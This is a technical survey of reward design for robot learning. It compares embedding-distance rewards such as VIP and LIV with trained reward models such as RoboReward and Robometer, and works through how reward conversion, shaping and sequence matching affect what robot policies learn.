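The researchers acknowledge two limits of VIP's design. A distance is the same in both directions, so VIP implicitly assumes that going from A to B is as easy as going back, which is not true of pouring. A single goal image also cannot specify how the robot should reach the goal.

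### What VIP's reward achieved

Ma and colleagues first tested VIP on 12 tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as opening a sliding door, from three camera positions. They specified each task only with an image of its end state. A planner repeatedly proposed 32 short sequences of actions, tried them in the simulator, and favoured those that ended nearest the goal in embedding space. VIP solved about 30% of the tasks this way, far more than any other encoder tested. When the arm started farther from the object, only VIP made substantial progress. With a stronger planner, VIP improved further, while several of the other encoders got worse.

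A real robot cannot try out 32 possible futures before each move, so the results from reinforcement learning, where VIP reached 40% success, are more relevant. With a reward given only on success, the same policy learned nothing, even though it still received VIP's embeddings as input. However, the quality of VIP's reward depended on the camera position. In eight of the 12 tasks, it closely tracked a carefully tuned hand-written reward from at least one position.

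The tests on a physical arm separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the policy's input. Ma and colleagues recorded about 20 demonstrations for each of four tasks and trained policies on them without further practice. One version used plain behaviour cloning. The other used reward-weighted regression, which also copies the recorded actions but weights each step by e^(τ × R), where R is how much the step reduced the distance to the goal. With τ = 0.1, the value they used for most tasks, a step that brings the robot 5 units closer counts 1.65 times as much as a neutral one, and a step that takes it 5 units away counts 0.61 times as much.

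The main competitor was R3M, an encoder with the same architecture, trained on the same Ego4D clips. Its training combines time-contrastive learning with written descriptions of the clips.

| Task (10 trials each) | R3M, cloning | R3M, with reward | VIP, cloning | VIP, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 10% | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| Push a bottle to a line | 50% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
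| Put a toy melon on a plate | 0% | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| Fold a towel | 0% | 0% | 20% | 90% |

For each encoder, the policy's input is the same in both columns, so the reward accounts for the increase. VIP's reward added 40 to 70 percentage points on every task. R3M's reward added 70 points on the drawer, more than VIP's did, but nothing on the two hardest tasks. The drawer was the only task whose recordings included failures (20, alongside ten demonstrations), and even a rough reward can help there by giving the failures less weight. With ten trials per figure, chance could easily explain the difference on the bottle but not the one on the towel.

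In the same experiment, Ma and colleagues trained VIP from scratch on each task's own recordings. The resulting policies never succeeded, and their movements nearly always triggered the robot's safety stop. Evidently, 20 or 30 short recordings are too few to train this kind of encoder, although they were enough to train a policy on top of a pretrained one.

### Good encoders and good rewards

Ma and colleagues counted bumps to measure how smoothly each encoder's distances shrink. A bump is a step where the distance to the last frame increases even though the recording is moving toward the goal. An agent that follows such a reward can get stuck before a bump, because the next useful move would lower its score. The team also tested each encoder on 12 simulated tasks as an input to imitation policies, without a reward.

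| Encoder | Steps that are bumps, robot recordings | Success as input for imitation |
|---|---|---|
| VIP | 24.3% | 53.6% |
| R3M | 32.3% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet, with labels | 36.6% | 41.8% |
| MoCo (ImageNet, without labels) | 38.0% | 45.0% |
| CLIP (images and captions) | 43.8% | 44.3% |

R3M worked slightly better as a policy input but clearly worse as a reward. An encoder can therefore capture everything a policy needs even when straight-line distance between its embeddings is a poor measure of progress. A policy network can learn to extract the useful features, whereas a distance formula uses every dimension as it is. An encoder's reputation in computer vision or imitation learning is thus weak evidence that it will provide a good reward.

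VIP's advantage seems to come from its loss, since training data does not explain it. R3M used the same clips, and two standard image-pretraining methods also gave poor rewards after training on Ego4D. The first term of VIP's loss seems to matter. A simpler value-learning loss without that term beat the older encoders when the arm started near the object, but fell well behind VIP when it started farther away.

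Still, VIP's estimated distance to the goal increased on about one step in four. The bump count also uses only recordings that move towards the goal, so it cannot show how the encoder scores failed attempts.

### Goals in words

An image of the finished task is sometimes hard to obtain before anyone has done the task. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extended VIP to goals described in words by combining its loss with CLIP's, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. The reward can then use the embedding of a sentence such as "apple in black pot" instead of a goal image. LIV started from CLIP's weights and was trained on 90,000 annotated clips of people in kitchens.

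Without fine-tuning, LIV was a weak reward for written goals. A planner guided by it solved 1.3% of tasks in the simulated kitchen and 29.7% in MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark. Fine-tuning on recordings from each simulator, including a modest 12,500 steps from the kitchen, raised these figures to 20.0% and 55.2%. The training objective also mattered. CLIP reached 15.2% in the kitchen when fine-tuned with LIV's loss, but only 3.2% with its own. Fine-tuning is a middle course between training an encoder from scratch and using a downloaded one unchanged, and it looks close to essential for written goals.

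*RoboCLIP* (2023) compares whole videos instead of frames. A pretrained video-and-language network embeds the recording of an episode and the demonstration, which can be a video or a sentence. The agent's reward is the similarity between the two embeddings at the end of the episode, and zero at every earlier step. This keeps the reward from fluctuating during the episode, but gives the agent no guidance until the episode is over.

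CLIP itself has another weakness as a reward: most of an image stays the same while a robot works, so the similarity to a sentence barely moves. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, add a penalty for resembling the start of the episode:

score = 0.7 × similarity(image, goal text) − 0.3 × similarity(image, first image)

Suppose an image of a closed drawer has a similarity of 0.20 to the text "The cabinet drawer is fully open". This first image has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the score is 0.7 × 0.20 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.16. Once the drawer is open, the similarity to the text is 0.24 and the similarity to the first image is 0.90, so the score is 0.7 × 0.24 − 0.3 × 0.90 = −0.102. Just over half of this improvement comes from the scene having changed, so an unrelated change, such as knocking a vase off the cabinet, could also raise the score.

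The researchers tested the score on frames from six successful simulated episodes at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion. The score rose in 13 of the 18 steps from one frame to the next, compared with about nine expected by chance. The last frame scored higher than the first in all six episodes, but the score rose at every step in only two. Small objects caused many of the errors. For example, the peg in an insertion task is about seven pixels long in the image that CLIP receives. In reinforcement learning, Reward-Zero sped up training and raised success rates when added to a hand-written reward, which is a much easier role than replacing one. The benchmark contains no failed attempts, so it cannot be used to estimate false positives.

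### Reusing the robot's own encoder

Many robots now run vision-language-action models, policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Such a policy already contains an image encoder, and its owner already has demonstrations. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the reward from only the encoder and the demonstrations.

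The frozen encoder embeds the last frame of every training demonstration, and the results form a bank of references for the task. When the robot finishes an attempt, the system finds the k references nearest to its final image and computes

d = average squared distance to those k references

score = e^(−d/τ)

where τ sets how quickly the score falls off. If the three nearest references lie at squared distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then d = 0.2, and with τ = 0.2 the score is e^(−1), or about 0.37. The score can be the minimum over the last few frames, so that a cube that passes over the container for an instant does not count as delivered. A threshold turns it into a verdict of success or failure.

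Comparing against the nearest references can handle several valid end states better than the averaged goal embedding of VIP and XIRL. If a cube may end up in either corner of a box, the bank keeps both end states, while their average may resemble neither. SRPO, a related method, takes its references from the policy's own successful rollouts.

*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, published in September 2026, is a proposal whose learning experiments have not yet been run. Schaffer and colleagues have an industrial arm that puts a cube into a container in 28 of 50 trials (56%), but it learned this purely by imitating 245 demonstrations. The plan assumes that an encoder that suits the policy will also give useful distances. VIP's results are a reason for caution, since R3M was much better at supporting a policy than at providing useful distances. The researchers list this assumption as their first question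 and plan to test the score on near misses, such as a cube held just above the container.

### From distances to reward models

These encoders get no training on where to place a failed attempt, such as a dropped cup, in the embedding space. Since 2025, robotics researchers have increasingly trained reward models, which score an attempt directly and can learn from failed attempts.

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) creates examples of failure by playing part of a successful demonstration backwards. If a demonstration has 100 frames, the system might play the first 60 and then rewind to frame 40, which looks like a robot grasping a cup and then dropping it. A small network on top of frozen image and text encoders learns to output progress that rises to 0.6 and then falls to 0.4. If the video doesn't match the instruction, the network learns to output zero.

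ReWiND compares a trained reward model with embedding rewards most directly. With five demonstrations for each of 20 simulated tasks, its reward outperformed LIV, a version of LIV fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, and RoboCLIP on 17 new tasks. It improved on competing methods by 23% to 74% across the researchers' measures of reward quality. The policies also received a bonus from a separate success signal, so the learned reward did not have to detect the end of the task by itself.

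#### RoboReward

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, fine-tuned two general vision-language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to watch a whole episode and output a score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion). Their raw material consisted mostly of successful robot demonstrations, plus a smaller set of robot trials that people had scored. They created failures in two ways:

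- They kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success for that instruction, a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf", and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove".
- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that the task remained unfinished.

A separate model checked the new labels and discarded doubtful ones, which left about 45,000 training examples. On a benchmark of 2,831 episodes with human-verified labels, the 4-billion-parameter model was off by 0.85 points on average, compared with 1.45 when it was trained without the artificial failures. The 8-billion-parameter model had an error of 0.67, slightly better than GPT-5 mini at 0.69 and well ahead of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 at 0.91. Those two comparison models date from 2025, so current general-purpose models may do better.

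#### Robometer

It is hard to give a score from 1 to 5 to a failed attempt that almost worked, went wrong, and then partly recovered. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Robometer* by asking only which of two attempts is better. At each frame, their 4-billion-parameter model estimates progress and the probability that the task is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which attempt is better.

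Progress targets come from successful demonstrations, where frame t of T has a target of t/T. For the preference objective, the model receives a success and a failure at the same task, videos of two different tasks with an instruction that fits only one, or a demonstration and a partly rewound copy. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the better video, so it is 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.69 at 0.5. Both videos always have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. Because preferences don't require progress targets, Liang and colleagues could train on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures that nobody had scored.

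Their ablation on unfamiliar scenes and robots is probably the best evidence for training on failures. One column shows how closely predicted progress follows time in successful videos. The other uses Kendall's tau to measure how well the final scores rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts.

| Training | Progress against time, successes only | Ranking of attempts (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
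| Progress and preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, with real failures | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The first column hardly changes, while the second doubles. A reward can rise almost perfectly through every successful video and still be poor at telling success from failure. VIP's bump count and the alignment and cycle-consistency scores have the same limitation, because none of them involve failed attempts. On the same ranking test, the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model scored 0.50.

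#### Results on robots

Both teams used their reward models to improve existing policies on physical arms by reinforcement learning.

| Task (20 trials) | Before training | With RoboReward | With other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 50% | Human judge 75%, Gemini 10% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 80% | Human judge 90%, Gemini 45% |
| One-stage task | 20% | 55% | Robometer 85% |
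| Two-stage task | 20% | 20% | Robometer 70% |

The first two rows are from Lee and colleagues, who used the larger RoboReward model, and the last two are from Liang and colleagues, who compared Robometer with the smaller RoboReward model. The one-stage training took at most 45 minutes, and people intervened only to reset the scene. RoboReward did worse there partly because it often gave the highest score for handling the wrong object.

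These results show that reward models work on real robots, but the evidence that they beat embedding distances is indirect. The rewards in both comparisons came from people or from other trained or prompted models, and neither team tested VIP or LIV. The indirect evidence comes from ReWiND, which beat LIV and RoboCLIP in its own tests. When Liang and colleagues trained ReWiND's kind of network on their million recordings, it scored 0.01 on the ranking test, compared with Robometer's 0.64. Robometer would probably also beat VIP on an ordinary tabletop task, though nobody has yet shown by how much.

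Reward models also lack some of the advantages of embedding rewards because they depend on written instructions, on knowing which recordings succeeded, and sometimes on human scores. They are also much larger and slower. Reward-Zero's CLIP score takes about 5 milliseconds per frame, while even a model that only captions the frame takes about two seconds.

### Which to choose

For a robot arm doing household or tabletop work, a public reward model such as Robometer is now the sensible first choice, especially if the goal is easiest to state in words. It needs no demonstration of the new task. Any available recordings of the robot's own failures are worth using for further training. On a separate set of 11,000 successes and failures, fine-tuning raised Robometer's ranking score from 0.44 to 0.80, and a lighter form that fits on one graphics card did almost as well. Fine-tuning the underlying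 vision-language model directly reached only 0.10, so most of the benefit came from starting with a reward model.

A frozen encoder trained for the purpose, such as VIP, is a reasonable alternative when there are about 20 demonstrations, a clear goal image and little computing power. That is too few demonstrations to train an encoder, so they should be used to train the policy and define the goal. Fine-tuning the encoder becomes worthwhile with thousands of recorded steps from the robot's own surroundings, and LIV's results suggest using a loss that accounts for time.

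Training an encoder for one task still makes sense when footage is plentiful and unlike anything in the public collections. Old video games were one such case, and microscope or underwater footage might be others. It also makes sense when the decisive detail is too small for a general encoder, as the seven-pixel peg was for CLIP. With either an encoder or a reward model, a few dozen recorded failures are worth keeping aside for testing, because a reward that looks excellent on demonstrations alone may rank real attempts badly, as the progress-only version of Robometer did.

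## Turning distance into a reward at each step

Each camera image can be scored by how similar its embedding from a frozen encoder is to the goal embedding. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that such scores often need normalising, thresholding or differencing before they can serve as rewards. The choice of conversion matters because the policy is trained to maximise the total reward over a whole rollout, and different conversions of the same similarities can produce totals that favour opposite behaviours.

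Let s(t) be the similarity at step t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let T be the last step.

| Reward | Formula at step t | When the agent gets guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Level | s(t), or −(1 − s(t)) as a negative distance | At every step |
| Difference | s(t) − s(t−1) | At every step |
| Threshold | 1 if s(t) is above c, otherwise 0 | Once the similarity passes c |
| Terminal | s(T) at the last step, 0 before it | At the end |

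Time-contrastive networks and XIRL use level rewards. The Atari agents receive a threshold reward at each checkpoint, and *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* uses its nearest-neighbour score as a terminal reward.

### One task, three rollouts

Suppose a robot arm has 20 steps to push a plug into a socket, starting from a similarity of 0. Success ends the rollout, and so does dropping the plug. Consider three rollouts:

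- Finishing: the similarity rises through 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and the plug is in at step 5.
- Lingering: the first four steps are the same, but from step 5 to step 20 the arm holds the plug just outside the socket, at 0.9.
- Quitting: the arm reaches 0.2 at step 1 and drops the plug.

| Reward | Finishing | Lingering | Quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, similarity | 3.0 | 16.4 | 0.2 |
| Level, negative distance | −2.0 | −3.6 | −0.8 |
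| Difference | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Threshold of 0.85, at every step | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| Threshold of 0.95, at every step | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Terminal | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

If the reward at each step is the similarity itself, lingering earns 2.0 over the first four steps and 16 × 0.9 = 14.4 over the rest, for a total more than five times what finishing earns. If the reward is negative distance, dropping the plug at once gives the highest return of the three behaviors. In both cases the encoder ranked the three outcomes correctly, with the near miss below the success and the drop far below both.

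### Lingering and early quitting

Negative distance here is the similarity minus 1, so a rollout's total drops by 1 for every step it lasts. The finishing rollout loses 5, the lingering one 20 and the quitting one 1, which changes how they rank. If all rollouts had the same length, their totals would drop equally and the ranking would stay the same.

This problem appeared earlier in adversarial imitation, where the reward comes from a discriminator. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects survival bias and termination bias. Both arise because the algorithm implicitly gives the state after the end of an episode a value of zero, which makes ending worse than continuing if every reward is positive and better if every reward is negative. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for this bias with a three-state task. The agent can alternate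 between two states until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. Every step earns +1 in one version of the task and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias does well on one version and badly on the other, so a single benchmark can make a biased method look good. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) removes the bias by also learning a reward for the state after the end.

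Several recent robotics papers report lingering under dense rewards, including hand-written ones:

- In *Sight Over Site* (2025), an inspection robot earned a positive reward for facing its target, and it exploited this by standing still while aligned. The researchers scaled the positive values down, which weakens the incentive without removing it.
- Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Dejavu*, correct the actions of a frozen robot policy. Their reward is the cosine similarity between the robot's next camera image and the next image in a similar past attempt. To discourage what they call "similar but no progress" behaviour, they added rewards for progress and movement, a cost per step, and a penalty for images that are already similar but barely improve or change. In one sample rollout the robot still idled near a good view, and the penalty cut its reward until it moved on.
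- In *Into My Arms* (2026), a robot that transports objects and people earned a reward at every step for precise placement. It raced to the goal to collect the reward for longer and placed the object less precisely. The researchers switched to rewarding the change in precision.

Early quitting seems rarer in this work, perhaps because few robot experiments let the policy end a rollout by failing, though a safety stop could allow it. According to *CriticHack* (2026), the automatic training recipe for Robometer also uses negative rewards. Each step's reward is −1 plus the predicted progress, until the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6, which gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. If predicted progress equals similarity, the totals are the negative-distance totals in the table. An agent can therefore avoid further negative rewards by triggering a false positive. If the near miss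 at step 5 were classified as a success, its total would be −2.0, the same as for the real success.

The simplest remedy is to run every rollout for the full 20 steps. With similarity as the reward, an arm that finishes and leaves the plug in place then earns 2.0 + 16 × 1.0 = 18.0, which is more than it would earn by lingering. With negative distance, an arm can no longer stop its losses by dropping the plug. Speed can still outweigh precision, as it did in *Into My Arms*. An arm that reaches a similarity of 0.5 at step 1 and holds an imprecise 0.95 from step 2 earns 18.55, more than the careful arm's 18.0.

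Another remedy is to give a large reward for completion. *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets it to at least ten times the total reward the robot can collect along the way. For the plug, where the level reward can add up to almost 20, the completion reward would be about 200. This works if the success signal is accurate, but the robot would also receive 200 for a false positive.

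### The difference reward

Under the difference reward, the intermediate similarities cancel:

(s(1) − s(0)) + (s(2) − s(1)) + … + (s(T) − s(T−1)) = s(T) − s(0)

An arm that stays at the near miss earns nothing after step 5, and one that moves away and comes back gains nothing overall. The total depends only on where the rollout starts and ends, so the difference and terminal rewards have the same totals in the table.

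The two rewards differ in timing, but some algorithms can't use that. The REINFORCE formula given earlier weights every action in a rollout by the total reward, so both rewards produce the same update. The difference reward speeds up learning only with algorithms that credit an action with just the rewards that follow it, or that learn the value of each state. Terminal rewards are still convenient for models that score whole videos, but the length of the rollout can then reveal the outcome. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) turned off early termination so that it couldn't reveal success to the agent.

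Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove in *ViStep-RL* that if the reward for moving from score a to score b depends only on those scores, and sums to zero over every loop, it must have the form h(b) − h(a). Let F(a, b) be this reward, where a loop is any route that returns to its starting score, and define h(x) = F(0, x). The loop 0 → x → 0 shows that F(x, 0) = −h(x). The loop 0 → a → b → 0 then gives h(a) + F(a, b) − h(b) = 0, so F(a, b) = h(b) − h(a). Any other reward computed from the two scores has a positive or negative total over some loop, which may be just staying at one score.

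*Dejavu* includes a term that rewards progress without penalizing lost progress, which fails this test. An arm that moves back and forth between 0.8 and 0.9 would gain 0.1 on each approach and lose nothing on each retreat, so the other penalties have to be large enough to outweigh this gain.

Chen and colleagues train models that inspect images over many steps, using a program instead of an encoder to verify each subgoal. Rewarding changes in verified progress raised the task completion rate by 3.2 percentage points compared with rewarding the level of progress at every step. The gain is smaller than in the plug example but in the same direction.

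The difference reward also limits the effect of consistent encoder errors. If each score can be off by up to 0.05, the total level reward can be off by up to 1.0 over 20 steps, while the total difference reward can be off by at most 0.1 over any number of steps. Individual difference rewards may be less reliable, though. In a 300-step task, average progress is about 0.003 per step, much smaller than an error of 0.05 in one image's score. Comparing images several steps apart would reduce this problem.

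*APEX* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to climb onto high platforms, uses a stricter rule. Each step earns 0 if it beats the best progress so far and −1 otherwise. Under this rule, the lingering arm would lose 15 points and the finishing arm would lose none. But an arm that improves by a tiny amount at every step would also lose none, and so would one that drops the plug after a single good step, so the rule needs a separate penalty for failure.

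Even with the plain difference reward, the robot may not get the plug into the socket. Suppose the last push either succeeds or knocks the plug back to 0.2, with no time for another try. Staying at the near miss earns 0.9, while pushing with a success probability of p earns p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 0.2 on average. Pushing is worthwhile only if p exceeds 87.5%. Adding a completion reward of 1 lowers this threshold to about 39%. The table's values are in the right order, but the margin between 1.0 for success and 0.9 for the near miss is small compared with the risk that a real robot takes at the end of a task.

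### Thresholds and scales

A threshold has to lie above the scores of near misses and below the scores of successes. The plug held outside the socket counts as a success at a threshold of 0.85 but not at 0.95. One can choose the value by scoring recorded successes and near misses with the same encoder. If the two groups' scores overlap, no threshold separates them, and the encoder or camera position has to change.

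Ending the rollout at a threshold, or giving the reward only once, limits how much an agent can collect by waiting above it. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, gives the reward only once. The bulb stays in its socket once installed, so a bonus at every step would reward the robot for waiting until time ran out. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus prevents accumulation but can still change which behaviour scores best.

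A soft threshold keeps some guidance but can bring lingering back. In Reward-Zero, Zhang and colleagues add this bonus at each step:

0.5 × (1 + gain) / (1 + e^(−10 × (s(t) − 0.7)))

where gain is the increase in similarity since the last step, or zero if it fell. The bonus is close to zero at a similarity of 0.2 and about 0.44 for an arm holding still at 0.9. With the difference reward as the base, finishing the plug task earns 2.2 and lingering earns 8.6. The researchers advise setting the threshold below the score expected at completion, so that the bonus starts during the approach. But this also makes it available to near misses. Its position depends on the encoder too. In the earlier drawer example, the CLIP score peaked at −0.102, so a threshold of 0.7 would leave the bonus almost permanently off.

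Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but the scale of an embedding reward matters when it is added to another reward. *Event2Reward* (2026) trains a model to predict progress from robot video. A version trained only on comparisons within a video ordered the frames best, but its predictions varied by only 0.0021 over an average rollout, which gives almost no guidance when added to a success reward of 1. Training on timestamps as well raised the range to 0.51, and policies learned faster. *SRPO* (2025) standardises each failed attempt's distance to the nearest group of successes, using the mean and standard deviation of the distances. This makes the reward less dependent on the encoder's units.

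Distance and cosine similarity also spread a difference reward differently over a task. Even for embeddings of length 1, which the two rank identically, they change at different rates:

| Progress | Gain in cosine | Reduction in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine rises from 0 to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Cosine rises from 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

With unsquared distance, closing the last tenth of the similarity gap earns more reward than closing the first half. If the similarities in the plug example are cosines, switching to distance lowers the success probability needed to justify the final push from 87.5% to about 65%. This is a good reason to prefer unsquared distance for precise tasks, provided the encoder is accurate near the goal, because errors there also have a larger effect on the reward.

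### Potential-based shaping

When a robot has an independent success signal, the embedding doesn't have to define the task and can instead guide the robot toward the goal. But poorly designed guidance can change what the robot learns to do. Klassen's lecture slides (2016) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at the goal. If each step in the right direction earns 3 extra points, a step forward earns a net 2 points and a step back loses 1. The agent gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, so repeating this forever earns more than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had observed this problem in a bicycle simulation in 1998, when their agent rode in circles around its starting point.

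Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified additional rewards that are safe. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and add

F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the original reward, where γ is the discount factor. Every policy that is optimal with the added reward is then optimal without it, and vice versa. For the bicycle with γ = 1, a potential that rises by 3 per step makes a step forward worth 2 and a step back −4. A round trip costs 2 points, as it did originally.

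The proof uses the Q-value, the expected discounted reward from taking an action in a state and acting optimally afterwards. Adding F lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(current state), so the best action stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without more knowledge of the task.

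The end of an episode needs special care. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that for an episode of N steps

shaped total = original total + γ^N × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The agent can influence the last state of an episode but not the first, so the last state's potential can change which behavior earns the most reward. In one counterexample, one ending is worth 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and another is worth 100 and has a potential of 10. Without discounting, the shaped rewards are 1,000 and 110, so an agent maximizing them should choose the ending worth 0. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit, fixes this.

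The code has to set a learned potential to zero at the end of an episode, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, because an encoder will usually give the finished task its highest similarity. In the plug example with γ = 1, the last step of a successful attempt then earns 1 for success and 0 − 0.8 from shaping. The totals are 1 for finishing and 0 for both lingering and quitting, the same as without shaping.

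Without the success reward, all three totals would be 0. The plain difference reward ranks the three rollouts correctly because it keeps the final similarity in the total. The theorem's condition rules this out, so the theorem doesn't apply to the plain difference reward. *Tev* (2026), which covers long tasks for AI agents, keeps the final potential so that failed attempts get graded scores. It gives up the theorem's guarantee but still scores every successful attempt above every failed one.

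*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even if the potential is inaccurate or changes during training. A false positive in the embedding can therefore waste training steps, but it can't make a failing policy optimal. This protection depends on an accurate success signal that doesn't come from the embedding.

### Discounting and VIP's difference reward

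VIP has no success signal. Ma and colleagues use the plain difference reward and justify it by splitting it in two. With S as the negative distance to the goal:

S(next) − S(current) = (1 − γ) × S(next) + [γ × S(next) − S(current)]

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.98 and a step reduces the distance to the goal from 10 to 9. The reward of 1 is the sum of 0.02 × (−9) = −0.18 and 10 − 0.98 × 9 = 1.18. The second term is a shaping term, so it doesn't affect which policy is best in a task that never ends. The first is a small penalty proportional to the remaining distance, which favors being close to the goal.

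Ma and colleagues conclude that the difference reward preserves the optimal policy. That policy is optimal for the embedding distance but may not be optimal for the task. For example, if the encoder assigned a distance of zero to a plug outside the socket, holding the plug there would be optimal under both rewards.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive essentially the same identity in *Robo-Dopamine* but treat it as a defect. They argue that, with discounting, the difference reward encourages a robot to find a state with high progress and stay there. That behavior suits VIP's goal-image tasks, which require staying close to the goal, but not an insertion that the robot has to complete.

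In the plug example, finishing still earns more than lingering after discounting. With γ = 0.9, finishing earns 0.82 and lingering earns 0.75. But discounting can make the return negative when finishing requires a detour. Suppose the arm has to pull the plug back from 0.9 to 0.5, then realigns it and k steps later reaches 1.0. The detour earns −0.4 + γ^k × 0.5. This is positive for up to 22 steps with γ = 0.99 but only up to 2 with γ = 0.9, so the difference reward is much safer with a discount factor close to 1.

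Under the difference reward, the agent gains nothing by ending the episode early, even with discounting, because staying in the last state forever would also earn no further reward.

Tan and colleagues replace the plain difference with γ × Φ(next) − Φ(current) and add a reward of 1 when predicted progress reaches 0.95. On three real-world tasks, average success was 85.0% with their formula and 41.3% without it, because robots trained without it reached "good-enough" states and stopped improving. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the formula's parts. But at γ = 0.99, the discount correction changes a step's reward by less than 0.01, so if the weaker version also lacked the completion reward, that reward probably caused most of the improvement. The completion reward depends on the same learned progress estimate as the shaping, so the guarantee doesn't protect against wrongly predicting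 progress of 0.95 or more.

### Learning speed

Shaping that preserves the best policy doesn't ensure that the agent finds it. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as adding the potential to the initial Q-values. The embedding therefore gives the agent an initial estimate of each state's value, which the agent corrects during training. The ideal estimate is the state's true value, and VIP's distances, which approximate the discounted number of steps to the goal, are a reasonable attempt at it.

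A poor guess can slow learning badly. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) discusses maze experiments in which a reward based on distance to the goal led agents into local optima, and others in which the length of the shortest path worked better than simple distance. A robot faces a similar problem when it must move away from an object before it can grasp it from the other side.

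*Event2Reward* compares learned rewards with a success signal alone in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. It uses its own progress score as a potential, which is set to zero at terminal states.

| LIBERO tasks | Success signal only | Robometer | Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 36.8% | 34.0% | 46.9% |
| Object | 47.4% | 60.6% | 72.2% |
| Goal | 66.4% | 56.4% | 76.3% |
| LIBERO-10 | 26.8% | 40.9% | 54.6% |

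Robometer's reward helped on two groups of tasks and clearly hurt on one, Goal, although the researchers had adapted it to the same recordings as their own model. Results on Spatial were slightly worse with it, but the difference is within the variation between runs. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) also adds an image-based potential to a success signal. Most of its eight simulated tasks were unsolvable without this or another dense reward, and neither was enough to solve an assembly task.

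The sign of the potential also matters early in training. If Φ is a negative distance and the terminal potential is zero, an agent that ends the episode by dropping the plug at a distance of 0.8 earns +0.8 on that step (with γ = 1). *Reward Machines* (2020) describes this effect, which makes every ending look attractive, even a bad one. If Φ is a similarity, every ending looks unattractive, because the last step takes back all the shaping reward earned so far. The total rewards favour the same policy in both cases, but an agent that has rarely succeeded may first learn to end episodes when Φ is a negative distance and to avoid ending them when Φ is a similarity. A success reward well above the range of the potential makes success stand out in either case.

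## Matching a whole sequence

A reward based on a goal embedding compares each image of the agent's progress with an image of the finished task, regardless of how the agent got there. Suppose a robot has to put a cup in a drawer and then close the drawer. The closed drawer looks the same with or without the cup, so a robot that closes it straight away gets as close to the goal image as one that does the whole task. The earlier frames of the demonstration show the cup going in. To use them, the reward has to compare the rollout with the whole demonstration, which requires a rule for matching the agent's frames to the demonstrator's.

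In the formulas below, d(t, j) is the distance between the embeddings of the agent's frame at step t and demonstration frame j. In the examples, the demonstration passes through three states, A, B and C, and the distance is 0 between two images of the same state and 1 between images of different states.

### Matching by the clock

The simplest rule compares frames at the same time step:

r(t) = −d(t, t)

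The pouring arm's reward worked this way. The rule enforces the order of the steps. If the demonstration is A, B, C, an agent that does C, B, A matches it only at the second step, so it loses 2 in total. But an agent that does the right thing one step late, A, A, B, also loses 2.

Even good demonstrations of the same task differ in timing. In an example from *SURE* (2026), which trains robots by direct imitation, the gripper approaches the object slowly and then closes quickly in one demonstration of a grasp, and moves at a more even speed in another.

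### Optimal transport

Optimal transport ignores the clock and looks for the cheapest way to pair the two sets of frames. Each of the agent's T frames carries 1/T of the total weight, and each of the demonstration's N frames has room for 1/N. A plan μ(t, j) specifies how much weight goes from agent frame t to demonstration frame j. The algorithm finds the plan with the lowest total of μ(t, j) × d(t, j), and the reward is each frame's share of that cost:

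r(t) = −Σ over j [ μ(t, j) × d(t, j) ]

Matching this way penalizes delays only slightly. Suppose the demonstration is A, B, C, D, E and the agent does A, A, B, C, D. Matching frames by time step gets four of the five wrong, for an average loss of 0.8 per step. Optimal transport pairs A, B, C and D correctly and mismatches only the extra A with E, for a total loss of 0.2.

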